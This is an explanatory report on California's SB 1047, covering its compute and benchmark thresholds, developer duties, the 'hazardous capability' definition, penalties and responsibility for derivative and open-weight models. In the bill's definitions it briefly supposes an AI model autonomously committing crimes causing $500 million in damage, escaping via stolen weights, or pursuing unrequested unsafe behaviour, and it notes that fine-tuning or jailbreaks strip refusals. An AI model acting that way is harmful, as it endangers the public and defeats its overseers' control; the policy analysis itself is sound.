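# California's SB 1047: the "Hazardous Capability" Definition and Responsibility for Derivative Models

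## What was SB 1047, and what did its first text require?

Senate Bill 1047 was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. His original text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was amended several times before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

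Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its "sponsors", which in Sacramento means the outside groups that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. According to *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did the most to draft the regulations. Economic Security California worked mostly on CalCompute, a public computing cluster the bill would also have created, and Encode Justice, a youth coalition, did the advocacy. Wiener had tried out the idea in 2023 with a framework bill, SB 294, which would have required AI labs to test their most advanced models for safety risks, as his office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The stated aim in 2024 was to make the few companies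 building extremely powerful models take reasonable care against serious harm. Wiener's office named attacks on critical infrastructure and novel biological weapons among the dangers in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

### Weights, training compute and open release

The kind of AI model at issue is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. During training, computers process huge quantities of text or other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, and models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, calls training compute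 a useful proxy for capability, which is why legislators like it as a dividing line.

SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. To count as a "computing cluster" under the bill, linked machines needed a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so a month is a better guess.

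Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights. A company might fine-tune a general model to make it better at drafting contracts, while someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Either use takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train the original model.

Who can fine-tune a model, and how freely, depends on how its developer releases it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can watch for misuse and cut a user off. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found in April 2024 that 38 of the 81 large models in its dataset had downloadable weights, mostly the smaller ones. The largest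 of these 38, Falcon-180B, took 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fifth as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 1/26 of the bill's threshold.

### Which models the bill covered

A model could become a "covered model" in any of three ways:

- **Compute.** Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024".
- **Benchmark performance.** One could reasonably expect it to perform similarly on the benchmarks in common use for state-of-the-art models, going by industry best practices and standard-setting organizations.
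- **General capability.** It fell below "the relevant threshold" on a specific benchmark but had otherwise similar general capability.

The words "in 2024" caused some confusion because, read literally, they might limit the compute test to training runs that year. Wiener soon agreed to remove them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the 2 April hearing, they should already have been removed in an earlier round of amendments.

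No model that existed in early 2024 met the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI roughly estimates 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which came out that March. Even the highest estimate is half the threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's office said a 10^26 run would cost over $100 million and promised that the bill created no new obligations for startups. Wiener also said that the covered models did not yet exist, and gave a political reason for targeting them, which was that a bill that affected no current product might meet less resistance.

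The benchmark test was where readers parted ways. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published the week of the bill's introduction, the policy analyst Dean Ball granted that the compute line was high and might not even catch GPT-4. But the benchmark test took no account of how much a developer had spent. Open-source developers compete on efficiency, Ball pointed out, and almost every week some small open model was matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters. So the bill would apply to startups after all. Ball also found the general-capability test baffling, since the drafters never defined the "relevant threshold". (It was probably meant to stop a developer from escaping by doing badly on one test.)

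How many models the clause covered depends largely on what their performance had to be similar to. The most natural reading is a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Nobody had built one, so its scores were unknown, but GPT-4 would presumably have fallen short of them. Some of the bill's defenders read the clause more loosely, as covering any model that matched the current state of the art, which would have included GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude. A small model that had caught up with GPT-3.5 would have fallen well short on either reading. Ball's point was stronger as a forecast. Training methods improve, so a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach every year, and a fixed performance threshold would in time have covered developers with modest budgets.

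*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold based on compute alone would miss those models, but the February definition would very likely have caught them because it included a benchmark test.

### The duties, in order of time

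The duties fell on the "developer", meaning whoever created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for the model. Cloud platforms, end users and companies that only built applications on someone else's model did not count as developers. People working from a derivative model, meaning a copy or adaptation of an existing one, were also excluded for most purposes. The bill did not exempt developers who released their models openly. It defined "open-source" models, but used the definition only in setting up an advisory committee.

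**Before training**, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination": a finding that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, which meant roughly the power to help someone cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage. If it could, it sent a certificate with its reasons to the Frontier Model Division, a new office inside California's Department of Technology, and was free of most of what followed. The law firm Benesch, in *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), told its clients that the bill would require developers to make this determination. That overstates it. The requirement was to find out *whether* one could make it, and a developer who could not was still allowed to train, on these conditions:

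- It had to secure the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers.
- It needed the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of the model.
- It had to implement all "covered guidance".
- It had to write a safety and security protocol, file a copy with the Division, put senior staff in charge of it and review it every year.

The protocol, the core of the scheme, had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent severe harm from one. It had to specify the tests and results that would provide this assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and state the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. Its requirements also had to be objective enough for a third party to check whether the developer had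 followed them.

"Covered guidance" included guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, along with industry best practices and the standards of standard-setting bodies. Ball objected in Hyperdimensional that a developer had to follow all of these at once, even though they could conflict. The drafters had partly addressed this problem by including only "applicable" official guidance and formal standards. But they put no such limit on best practices, which included anything "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector", so it would have been hard to tell which practices counted.

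The developer had to hold off on training a model if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. The bill did not define "unreasonable".

**After training**, a developer without a positive safety determination had to run the capability tests from its protocol. If the results were good, it could make the determination then, and it would file a second certificate with its methods and findings. The filing deadline is unclear ("within 90 days and no more than 30 days after" the start of public use), but He took it to mean thirty days after release.

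**Before release**, a developer that still could not make the determination could go ahead, but it first had to put reasonable safeguards in place to keep people from using the model's hazardous capabilities to cause severe harm. It also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that such harm could be traced to the model and to the user responsible, and it had to set terms for those who built derivative models. The "unreasonable risk" test applied again, this time to the release.

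**Once the model was in use**, the same developer had to send the Division a certification of compliance every year, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certification had to state what hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, and how likely the protocol was to be insufficient.

The bill required every developer of a covered model, with or without a positive safety determination, to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls around a hazardous capability, unauthorized use of such a capability, and a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested.

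Under separate rules, operators of large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut the work down in an emergency.

### Enforcement and the perjury clause

The bill made California's Attorney General responsible for enforcement, with a duty to "commence a civil action" on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. The court could then choose among three kinds of remedy.

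The first remedy was preventive relief: injunctions, restraining orders and, at most, an order to delete the model and its weights. The introduced text required "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety" only for this remedy. The second was other relief the court saw fit to order, including damages for "persons aggrieved" and a full shutdown. The third was a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's non-labor development cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model with $100 million in non-labor costs, the penalty would be up to $10 million for the first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

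So a developer could in principle have had to pay a penalty or shut its model down over a breach that hurt nobody, such as a missing protocol or a late incident report. Senator Scott Wiener's office had described a milder bill, under which the Attorney General would step in when a developer caused severe harm or its negligence posed an imminent threat. The text soon moved closer to that description. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the 20 March version, damages and shutdown orders also depended on harm or imminent risk, though penalties still did not. Many later accounts of the bill are based on that version or one after it.

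Private citizens could not sue under the act. According to He, the sponsors had discussed letting them but ended up with a narrower bill. People could still sue for injuries under existing law, and the Frontier Model Division was to draft model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a hazardous capability. One factor for the jury would be how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of its peers.

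A developer who made a positive safety determination before training a model had to certify the basis for it "under penalty of perjury". This was the only criminal element in the scheme, and "perjury" was probably its most alarming word for engineers. Perjury in California requires a willful statement that the signer knows to be false, so an honest misjudgment, presented as a judgment with its reasons, is not perjury. Ball overstated the risk in Hyperdimensional, concluding that anyone who signed the form and turned out to be wrong about the model's safety would be guilty of a felony. Still, the clause asked an individual to sign, at some personal risk, a prediction about a model that did not yet exist.

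The perjury wording appears only in the provision on the certificate before training, not in those on the certificate after testing or the annual certification. The official digest at the front of the bill can make it seem to apply to the annual filing too, because the digest's sentence about expanding the crime of perjury comes directly after its description of that filing.

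## What counted as a hazardous capability, and how could a developer be exempted?

Most of the February duties turned on the term "hazardous capability". A developer that could rule one out escaped them, and a developer that could not had to test for one and guard against its use. In section 22602(n), the State of California's drafters defined the term as a covered model's capability to be used to enable any of four harms:

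- (A) Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
- (B) Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure do at least $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones.
- (C) An AI model does at least $500 million of damage by acting autonomously in a way that would violate California's Penal Code if a human did it.
- (D) Other threats to public safety and security reach a comparable severity.

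The bill called any event on this list a "critical harm." A model could have a hazardous capability even if no one ever used that capability to cause a critical harm.

The drafters never specified how many deaths or injuries make "mass casualties". They defined critical infrastructure broadly, as anything whose loss would be debilitating for security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. The crime in harm (C) is committed by "an artificial intelligence model", which, oddly, need not be the covered model. A covered model that helped someone build an agent that commits such a crime would therefore seem to count.

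Harm (D) is the most loosely defined. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who went through the bill clause by clause, argued that a $500 million loss alone could not satisfy (D), because then (B) and (C) would have no purpose. (B) requires an attack on infrastructure and (C) requires autonomy, so (D) presumably needs some aggravating feature too. His example was a very large riot. A court would probably have agreed, but a cautious company lawyer would still have worried more about (D) than about the other harms.

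### The comparison clause

A model's ability to help with one of these harms counted as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Because of the word "a", the clause compares the real world with one where the criminals have no covered model at all, rather than one where they lack only this model.

Under the bill's test, a model has a hazardous capability if the harm would be much harder to cause without access to any covered model. Suppose two rival companies each offer a covered model, the two models give equally good help with an attack on the power grid, and someone uses one of them to do $600 million of damage. Both models have the capability, because the attack would be much harder if neither were available. If the test removed only the model that was used, its developer could argue that the attacker would have switched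 to the rival's. The rival could argue the same if its own model had been used, so neither model would have a hazardous capability, and each new dangerous model on the market would strengthen every developer's defense.

The comparison still includes everything else, such as textbooks, search engines, human experts and any AI model too weak to be covered. If an uncovered model could have helped just as much with the grid attack, neither rival had a hazardous capability.

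If a model that people use for ordinary email were powerful enough to be covered, as most email tools would not be, criminals could use it to write messages that trick a water utility's staff into installing malware. Humans and weaker models can write such messages too, so if the emails were the model's only contribution, the attack would have been about as easy without it, and this use would not count as a hazardous capability. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, Ball asked whether using GPT-4 to write a phishing email against a wastewater plant would count, and answered "quite possibly so". But GPT-4 was probably not a covered model, and the comparison clause would exclude the email even if it were.

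The case is harder to judge if the gang uses the model for everything, including translating, fixing code, planning and keeping the accounts. None of these tasks is dangerous, and any other covered model would have done them as well. But without any covered models, the gang would be slower and less competent, and the attack might well be significantly more difficult. Under a literal reading of the clause, general usefulness would then count as a hazardous capability, and every good covered model would have it. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, but nothing in the definition ruled it out.

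The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the bill would in effect ban any open model that improved on the existing ones, even if it didn't increase the total damage. The FBI had reported about $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime in 2023. If losses stayed at that level and about 5 percent of cybercriminals used whichever open model was the most capable, that model would be linked to $625 million in losses, which is above the bill's damage threshold.

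This reading of the bill goes too far. The FBI's total adds up a huge number of unrelated frauds, while (B) required the incidents to be related and to involve critical infrastructure. The bill also didn't ban models with a hazardous capability, since a developer could release one with safeguards as long as no unreasonable risk remained. But Pope was right that, under the clause, a model could have a hazardous capability even if it made no attack any easier than its competitors did.

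Mowshowitz proposed to fix this by changing the baseline to a world where criminals still have access to covered models "known to be safe". The email model would then no longer count as hazardous, because the gang could have used a safe model for its office work. The two grid-attack models would still count, because neither is known to be safe and so neither belongs in the baseline for the other. (Testing each model's own marginal contribution would also have cleared the email model, but it would have cleared both grid-attack models too.) However, someone has to decide which models are safe before anyone can apply Mowshowitz's test. If one model is wrongly judged safe, the test becomes too lenient for all the others. The Legislature later changed the baseline.

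### The modification clause

Under the second paragraph of the definition, a capability counted as hazardous even if the model showed it only after fine-tuning and other changes "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities".

The clause focused on what a model, open or closed, could do once its refusals were removed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but experiments on open-weight models have shown that these refusals are easy to remove. Testing a model as released might therefore show only how well it refuses.

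An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March that the clause covered cases where outsiders "essentially jailbreak the model". If anything, that understates the clause, because a jailbreak is usually a prompt that gets around the model's refusals without changing its weights, and the experts in the clause could retrain the model. Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) quotes the clause as evidence that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm". The definition covered only four kinds of very large harm, but it put no limit on the time, data or computing power the experts could use.

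If the experts trained a model that had never seen any chemistry on a stack of weapons manuals, it would seem unfair to blame the original model for what it learned from them, and the bill did not always do so. The comparison clause still applied, because the modification clause only reached capabilities "described in paragraph (1)". The covered model therefore had no hazardous capability if the same manuals would have made an uncovered model just as dangerous. It did have one if only a covered model was strong enough to make good use of the manuals. That result seems about right, but to reach it a developer would have had to train both kinds of model on the manuals or guess the results.

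### Was $500 million too high or too low?

Pope called $500 million "absolute peanuts" next to anything that matters to a whole economy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, thought the figure was far too high. The Institute supported the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted its letter. It wanted Wiener to drop the figure for both cyberattacks and autonomous crime, partly because developers would find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It also pointed out that the bill inconsistently counted property damage for those two harms but not for weapons, which had to cause mass casualties. A radiological bomb that killed few people but made a city center uninhabitable could have qualified only under (D).

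The Institute was right about testing. An evaluator can check whether a model finds a flaw in the software that controls a power station and writes working code to exploit it. The dollar value of the resulting damage depends on the target, the defenders and luck, which no laboratory test measures. But removing the dollar figure would have made helping with any attack on infrastructure, however small, a hazardous capability. Hardly any developer of a strong model could have ruled that out, so the exemption would have been nearly useless.

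The point about weapons is harder to answer, since the same $500 million threshold could have applied there too. Mowshowitz complained more modestly that the bill did not adjust the figure for inflation, so the threshold would fall a little every year in real terms. The figure still appears in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* from August 2024.

### The positive safety determination

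To make a positive safety determination, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or "may come close" to having one, after allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for post-training modifications.

This made the test stricter than the definition, because a model that fell just short of having a hazardous capability would fail it. The test also covered more modifications than those experts might make to demonstrate such a capability. It included any change to the model's capabilities after training, such as giving it access to tools or data, removing its safeguards or building it into other software.

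The coalition objected that nobody could tell what a "reasonable" margin was. The bill largely left that to the developer, whose safety protocol had to explain how its tests included a reasonable margin. For example, a developer might have treated a model as dangerous once it could do half the steps of a biological attack. This gave developers flexibility, but they would have learned whether their margin was wide enough only when somebody challenged it.

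Opponents often described the standard as a guarantee. Ball wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" the absence of a hazardous capability, and R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made the same complaint after the renaming. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the confidence threshold for safety among the four most significant points that opponents misrepresented. "Reasonably exclude" does require less than a guarantee, and a developer who could not meet the standard had broken no rule. But the standard was still hard to meet for a frontier model.

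Developers of models behind the frontier had an easier route. A developer could make a positive safety determination if its model would score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than either an uncovered model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had a positive safety determination. So once one company had cleared a strong model, others could clear weaker ones by comparison, even before training them. Only companies at the frontier would have needed to justify a determination without such a comparison.

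Mowshowitz worried about loopholes here in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024), and asked how a developer was supposed to know a model's scores before training it. Developers can forecast general performance fairly well from the compute they plan to use, but forecasting the score on every benchmark is harder. General benchmarks can also miss specialized abilities. A model trained heavily on virology might score below a cleared model on all of them and still give better help with making a pathogen. By 16 April the text also required that the new model not have "greater general capability", but a model could meet that requirement and still be more capable in virology. And if the first determination was wrong, every model cleared by comparison with it was cleared on a mistaken basis.

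### When a developer got it wrong

An "unreasonable" determination gave no protection. A determination was unreasonable if the developer reached an inaccurate result because it had failed to account for weaknesses in its testing or for reasonably foreseeable risks. A risk counted as foreseeable if any of several parties had identified it by the time of release, including the federal AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, testing organizations that either of them cited, and any other developer of a comparable model.

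This was fairly generous to a developer that missed something nobody had thought of, but it was harsh in two respects. The cut-off was the model's release, so a developer that certified before training had to keep up with everything that came to light between then and release. The other developer also did not need to have published its finding, so the rule, read literally, could have made a determination unreasonable because of a rival's private discovery.

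The 20 March version added a rule treating a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. Because the 30 days ran from the end of training, a developer that found its mistake six months after release could not use the rule, though it could still argue that its determination had been reasonable. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) states that a good-faith error reported in time does not make an exemption unreasonable.

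Some supporters of regulation thought this too forgiving. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, objected that a developer that reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion would not have violated the act. Weil preferred strict liability, which the bill did not impose. Under strict liability, developers pay for the harm their models cause whether or not anyone can prove carelessness. On this view, companies should bear the risk of being wrong about their own models because they know the most about them.

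### The "catch-22" and the renaming

The industry coalition argued in March that the bill made it impossible to train a frontier model. A developer has to train and test a model to make a positive safety determination, but according to CalChamber, the developer "cannot train a model until such a determination is made". CalChamber called this a "perpetual catch-22".

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, developers only had to find out whether they could determine that a model qualified for an exemption. The committee thought most developers probably could not make that determination before training. They could then train the model under safeguards and try again afterwards.

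The bill's text supports the committee. One subdivision lists what a developer must do before training a model that has no positive safety determination, and the next requires capability tests after that training is complete. Neither requirement would make sense if training such a model were illegal. Ball had made a related charge in Hyperdimensional, that the bill would apply the precautionary principle to all AI development. Mowshowitz replied that the determination was an "escape clause" from the other duties.

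The duty not to start training while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained still has a smaller version of the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* says this rule makes less sense than the others, because developers can test a model for danger after training but not before.

That is a fair complaint about the drafting, but it was still possible to meet the duty. It concerned the risk that remained, presumably after the other safeguards. A company can judge how secure its servers are, and whether it could shut the model down, without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. Results from smaller models would help it estimate those capabilities.

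On 16 April the Legislature renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption". It also changed "shall" to "may", so a developer was no longer required to determine whether its model qualified. The test for qualifying stayed the same, including the words "reasonably exclude" and the margin for safety.

In a letter of 8 May, SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), the same coalition dropped the catch-22 passage and called the renaming "a distinction without a difference". That was mostly right, because a developer without an exemption still had to put the same safeguards in place. The new wording did remove the duty to go through the exercise before training, and it made plain that the exemption was optional. That should have ended the confusion about whether anyone needed one, but the coalition still opened its May letter by saying the bill would require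 a positive safety determination before training. CalChamber was still telling its readers the same thing in August, after the June amendments had abolished the exemption.

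## What did the original developer owe for other people's versions, and why did open-source developers object?

A developer deciding whether its covered model had a hazardous capability had to consider what outside experts could turn the model into. The February text also required the original developer to take precautions against what other people might build from the model after its release.

### A definition without an upper limit

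SB 1047's February text defined a "derivative model" as any AI model derived from another, including a modified or unmodified copy and a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. Someone who downloaded a model and ran it unchanged therefore had a derivative model, as did a company that fine-tuned it for legal work or built it into a tutoring app.

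The bill's definition of a derivative model set no limit on how much another developer could change the original. Mowshowitz imagined a company, Acme, that takes Meta's largest Llama 3 model and trains it with another 10^27 operations to make "Acme-5". Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train that model, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, so Acme would have done about 96 percent of the training. Acme-5 would still have been a derivative model, and Acme would have escaped nearly all of the bill's duties. If the Llama model was not powerful enough to be covered, it is unclear whether anyone would have been responsible for Acme-5.

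Quintin Pope pointed out that the same thing could happen with any open model, however harmless. Another critic, who writes as xlr8harder, said a developer arguably could not safely release even untrained weights, which are random numbers. Mowshowitz expected regulators and courts to reject such results, but still called the wording a loophole and wanted it fixed.

Ball found the exception for independently trained models ambiguous. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, he observed that someone who fine-tunes Llama trains it independently of Meta, although the result is not an independent model. The exception probably does not cover a fine-tuned Llama, because it applies only to models trained "entirely" independently, and a fine-tuned Llama still depends on Meta's training.

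### What the original developer had to do

These duties applied to a covered model without a positive safety determination:

- **The safety protocol.** If the developer relied on its model having no hazardous capability, the protocol also had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not enable others to produce a derivative model with one.
- **Training.** The developer could not start if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use a derivative model to cause a critical harm.
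- **Safeguards before release.** It needed reasonable safeguards to prevent people from causing critical harm with a derivative model, and from using the original to create a derivative "that was used to cause a critical harm".
- **Terms for others.** It had to set reasonable requirements for the developers of derivative models, again to prevent critical harm.
- **Release.** It could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained, including a risk from derivatives.

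The past tense in "was used" is odd, because the developer had to install these safeguards before anyone had used a derivative. No one could say which derivatives the clause covered until after a disaster. The required terms were also much more useful to a closed company, which can cut off a customer who breaks them. An open developer can write a license that forbids weapons work, but a terrorist who has downloaded the weights will ignore it.

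People who built on the model had almost no duties, because the main provisions applied only to "nonderivative" models. Mowshowitz wrote in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that all the requirements fell on the original developer, which is nearly right. But the duty to report safety incidents had no exception for derivatives, so a company that made its own version of a covered model would apparently have had to report incidents too.

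Senator Wiener presented this arrangement as a protection for small developers, promising in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that startups in garages and teenagers tinkering with open weights would not have to do anything. The bill instead made the company that had trained the original model responsible for their versions. SIIA's coalition complained in a letter that developers might be liable for downstream uses "over which they have no control".

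### Reasonable precaution or liability?

Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill's duty to take reasonable precautions. If a gang had fine-tuned a released model and used it to black out a city, the blackout alone would not have put the developer in breach. The Attorney General would have had to show that the safeguards were unreasonable, that the developer had released the model despite an unreasonable risk, or that it had broken another duty in the bill. Weil preferred strict liability for this reason. Wiener wrote in his open letter that he had personally rejected automatic liability.

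People could already sue AI developers for negligence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of existing law, the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener argued that this risk of being sued was much broader than the one in his bill, because any injured person can sue over a model of any size.

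The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also known as a16z, replied on 2 August that the bill did create new liability. It was writing about a later version, but its two main points also apply to the February text. It argued first that contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. That matters less for the harms in this bill, since the residents of a blacked-out city have no contract with the developer. Its second point, correctly, was that the Attorney General would gain new powers to seek large penalties and shutdown orders.

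Mowshowitz thought the bill might even protect developers, because they could point in court to the precautions they had taken. Those precautions could have helped as evidence, but the February text made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other law, so compliance would not have been a complete defense to a private lawsuit.

Critics still expected the duty to work much like liability for other people's acts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control the copies, and if users can easily remove the safeguards, the only effective precaution may be to keep the weights private. After a catastrophe, a court might decide that a reasonable developer would have done so.

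Understanding AI described how Meta's lawyers would see this. When a law has two plausible meanings and one of them could cost millions, a good lawyer advises the safer course, which here means not publishing. It was also unclear whether Meta could defend a release by pointing to its benefits, such as helping to find security flaws before attackers do. People occasionally turn trucks into bombs, but nobody would make truck manufacturers certify that this will never happen. The phrase "unreasonable risk" left some room for this argument, because courts often weigh a risk against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct, though the bill did not require this.

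John Pressman, who had doubts about the bill but expected some regulation, suggested adding a test to it that would compare the extra harm from releasing the weights with the extra benefit, following the example of the Federal Trade Commission. Mowshowitz was open to a cost-benefit test but disliked that example because the Commission usually acts after a product is out. Nobody can recall published weights, so the test would have to come before release.

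### Would the bill have ended open releases?

In February Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He based this mainly on the safeguards required before release, which he thought made it impossible to publish a model without a positive safety determination, or even to let people run it privately on their own devices.

Mowshowitz answered in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that the bill did not ban any existing open model, and that almost all open models are derivatives of others and so "fine by default". Ball then narrowed his claim, saying he had meant new open-source *foundation* models, the large general models from which most others come. He argued that the freedom to make derivatives is not worth much if nobody can lawfully publish a model to derive them from.

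This version of the claim is much stronger but still too broad, because a developer with a positive safety determination could have published its model's weights. The rule would have affected only open models that were powerful enough to be covered and whose developers could not rule out a hazardous capability. That could have been no models or every new frontier model, depending on what the models could do, which nobody knew in 2024.

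Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the lab Answer.AI, thought that no developer could ever rule it out. He had already objected in April, when Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, wrote to the bill's authors. In June, Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, set out the technical argument:

1. More than 99 percent of the computing time in training usually goes into a "base model", which learns to predict missing words.
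2. In learning to do this well, the base model becomes a general-purpose tool, which others can quickly and cheaply adapt to almost any task.
3. Nobody can therefore show before release that it will be safe in every use.
4. A law that requires such a showing prevents the release of the model.

Howard proposed regulating the deployment of AI systems, meaning their use in a working product or service, but not the release of model weights. Mowshowitz replied that this would not work for dangerous capabilities. He argued that once they are on the internet, the state can only punish misuse after a catastrophe or watch everyone closely enough to prevent it.

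The third step is also a hasty inference about the February text. A weak model can be as adaptable as a strong one, but cheap fine-tuning will not make the weak model good at designing pathogens. The developer had to reasonably exclude a few extreme capabilities, and could do that without showing every use would be harmless.

The machine-learning pioneer Andrew Ng also wanted to regulate uses. His *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, so regulators should look at the blender or the bomb. Ng complained that the "hazardous capability" rule required developers to ensure something practically impossible.

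But the bill did not make developers liable for every harmful use, or require them to ensure that none occurred. The motor analogy also ignores the comparison clause, which covered only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A bomb maker can get a motor anywhere. Ng made a stronger point when he noted that jailbreaks defeat the safeguards of closed models too. Mowshowitz agreed, and wanted developers of closed models to assume in their tests that users would get past the refusals. After release, however, the developer of a closed model can still block an account or change the model.

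Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, gave the view of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Among other things, he criticized the duty to make a model's actions traceable, comparing it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. He was criticizing the August version, but the February text had a similar duty, limited to what was "reasonably possible", which is probably very little for a copy on a stranger's computer.

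Some critics supported the bill's aims. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that develop or host open software and models, asked Wiener to change the bill so that it wouldn't harm the open-source community. Weil accepted that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development but thought the danger justified this. He also saw little sense in spending public money to compete with China while giving China the most powerful American models.

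### Could anyone shut down a downloaded model?

A developer without a positive safety determination had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The February text defined this as stopping the model, its copies and its derivatives on every machine "within custody, control, or possession of a person".

Critics took this as a demand for a kill switch that worked on every copy, which no open-source developer could provide. Brooks noted that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in one month.

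Wiener said the duty covered only models in the developer's possession and ended once the developer released the weights. In his July letter, he added that this had always been his intent and that a recent amendment made it "crystal clear". He repeated the point in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren. Andreessen Horowitz still disagreed in August. It read the amended text as exempting only derivatives outside the developer's control, so the duty would cover every copy of the covered model itself.

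The February wording was unclear because it said "a person" instead of "the developer". Every computer is in some person's possession, so a literal reader could take the wording to cover all of them. But then the words about custody and control would have no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. Wiener's interpretation was therefore the better one, although a developer could reasonably have wanted it in writing.

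Mowshowitz agreed with Wiener about what the shutdown definition meant but disliked the result. He argued that the point of an emergency shutdown is to stop the model everywhere. A company that kept its model private had to be able to stop it completely, while one that had given it to millions of people only had to turn off its own machines. Wiener himself called the provision "more friendly" to open developers than to closed ones.

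Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, much as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That would be a serious problem if every downloaded copy contained a hidden switch, but a company that only has to stop the model on its own servers doesn't need to put a switch in the copies.

### Cheap and costly modifications

Mowshowitz thought responsibility should depend on how much work the second party had done. Another critic, Nick Moran, had compared the derivative-model rule to a ban on selling blank books, since the buyer might write something dangerous in one. Mowshowitz replied that most of the work in making a book is choosing and writing the words. He argued that the modifier should answer for the result if turning a model into a weapons expert costs about as much as training it did, because the original model is then like a blank book. If a little fine-tuning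 is enough, the original developer has done most of the work and should be responsible.

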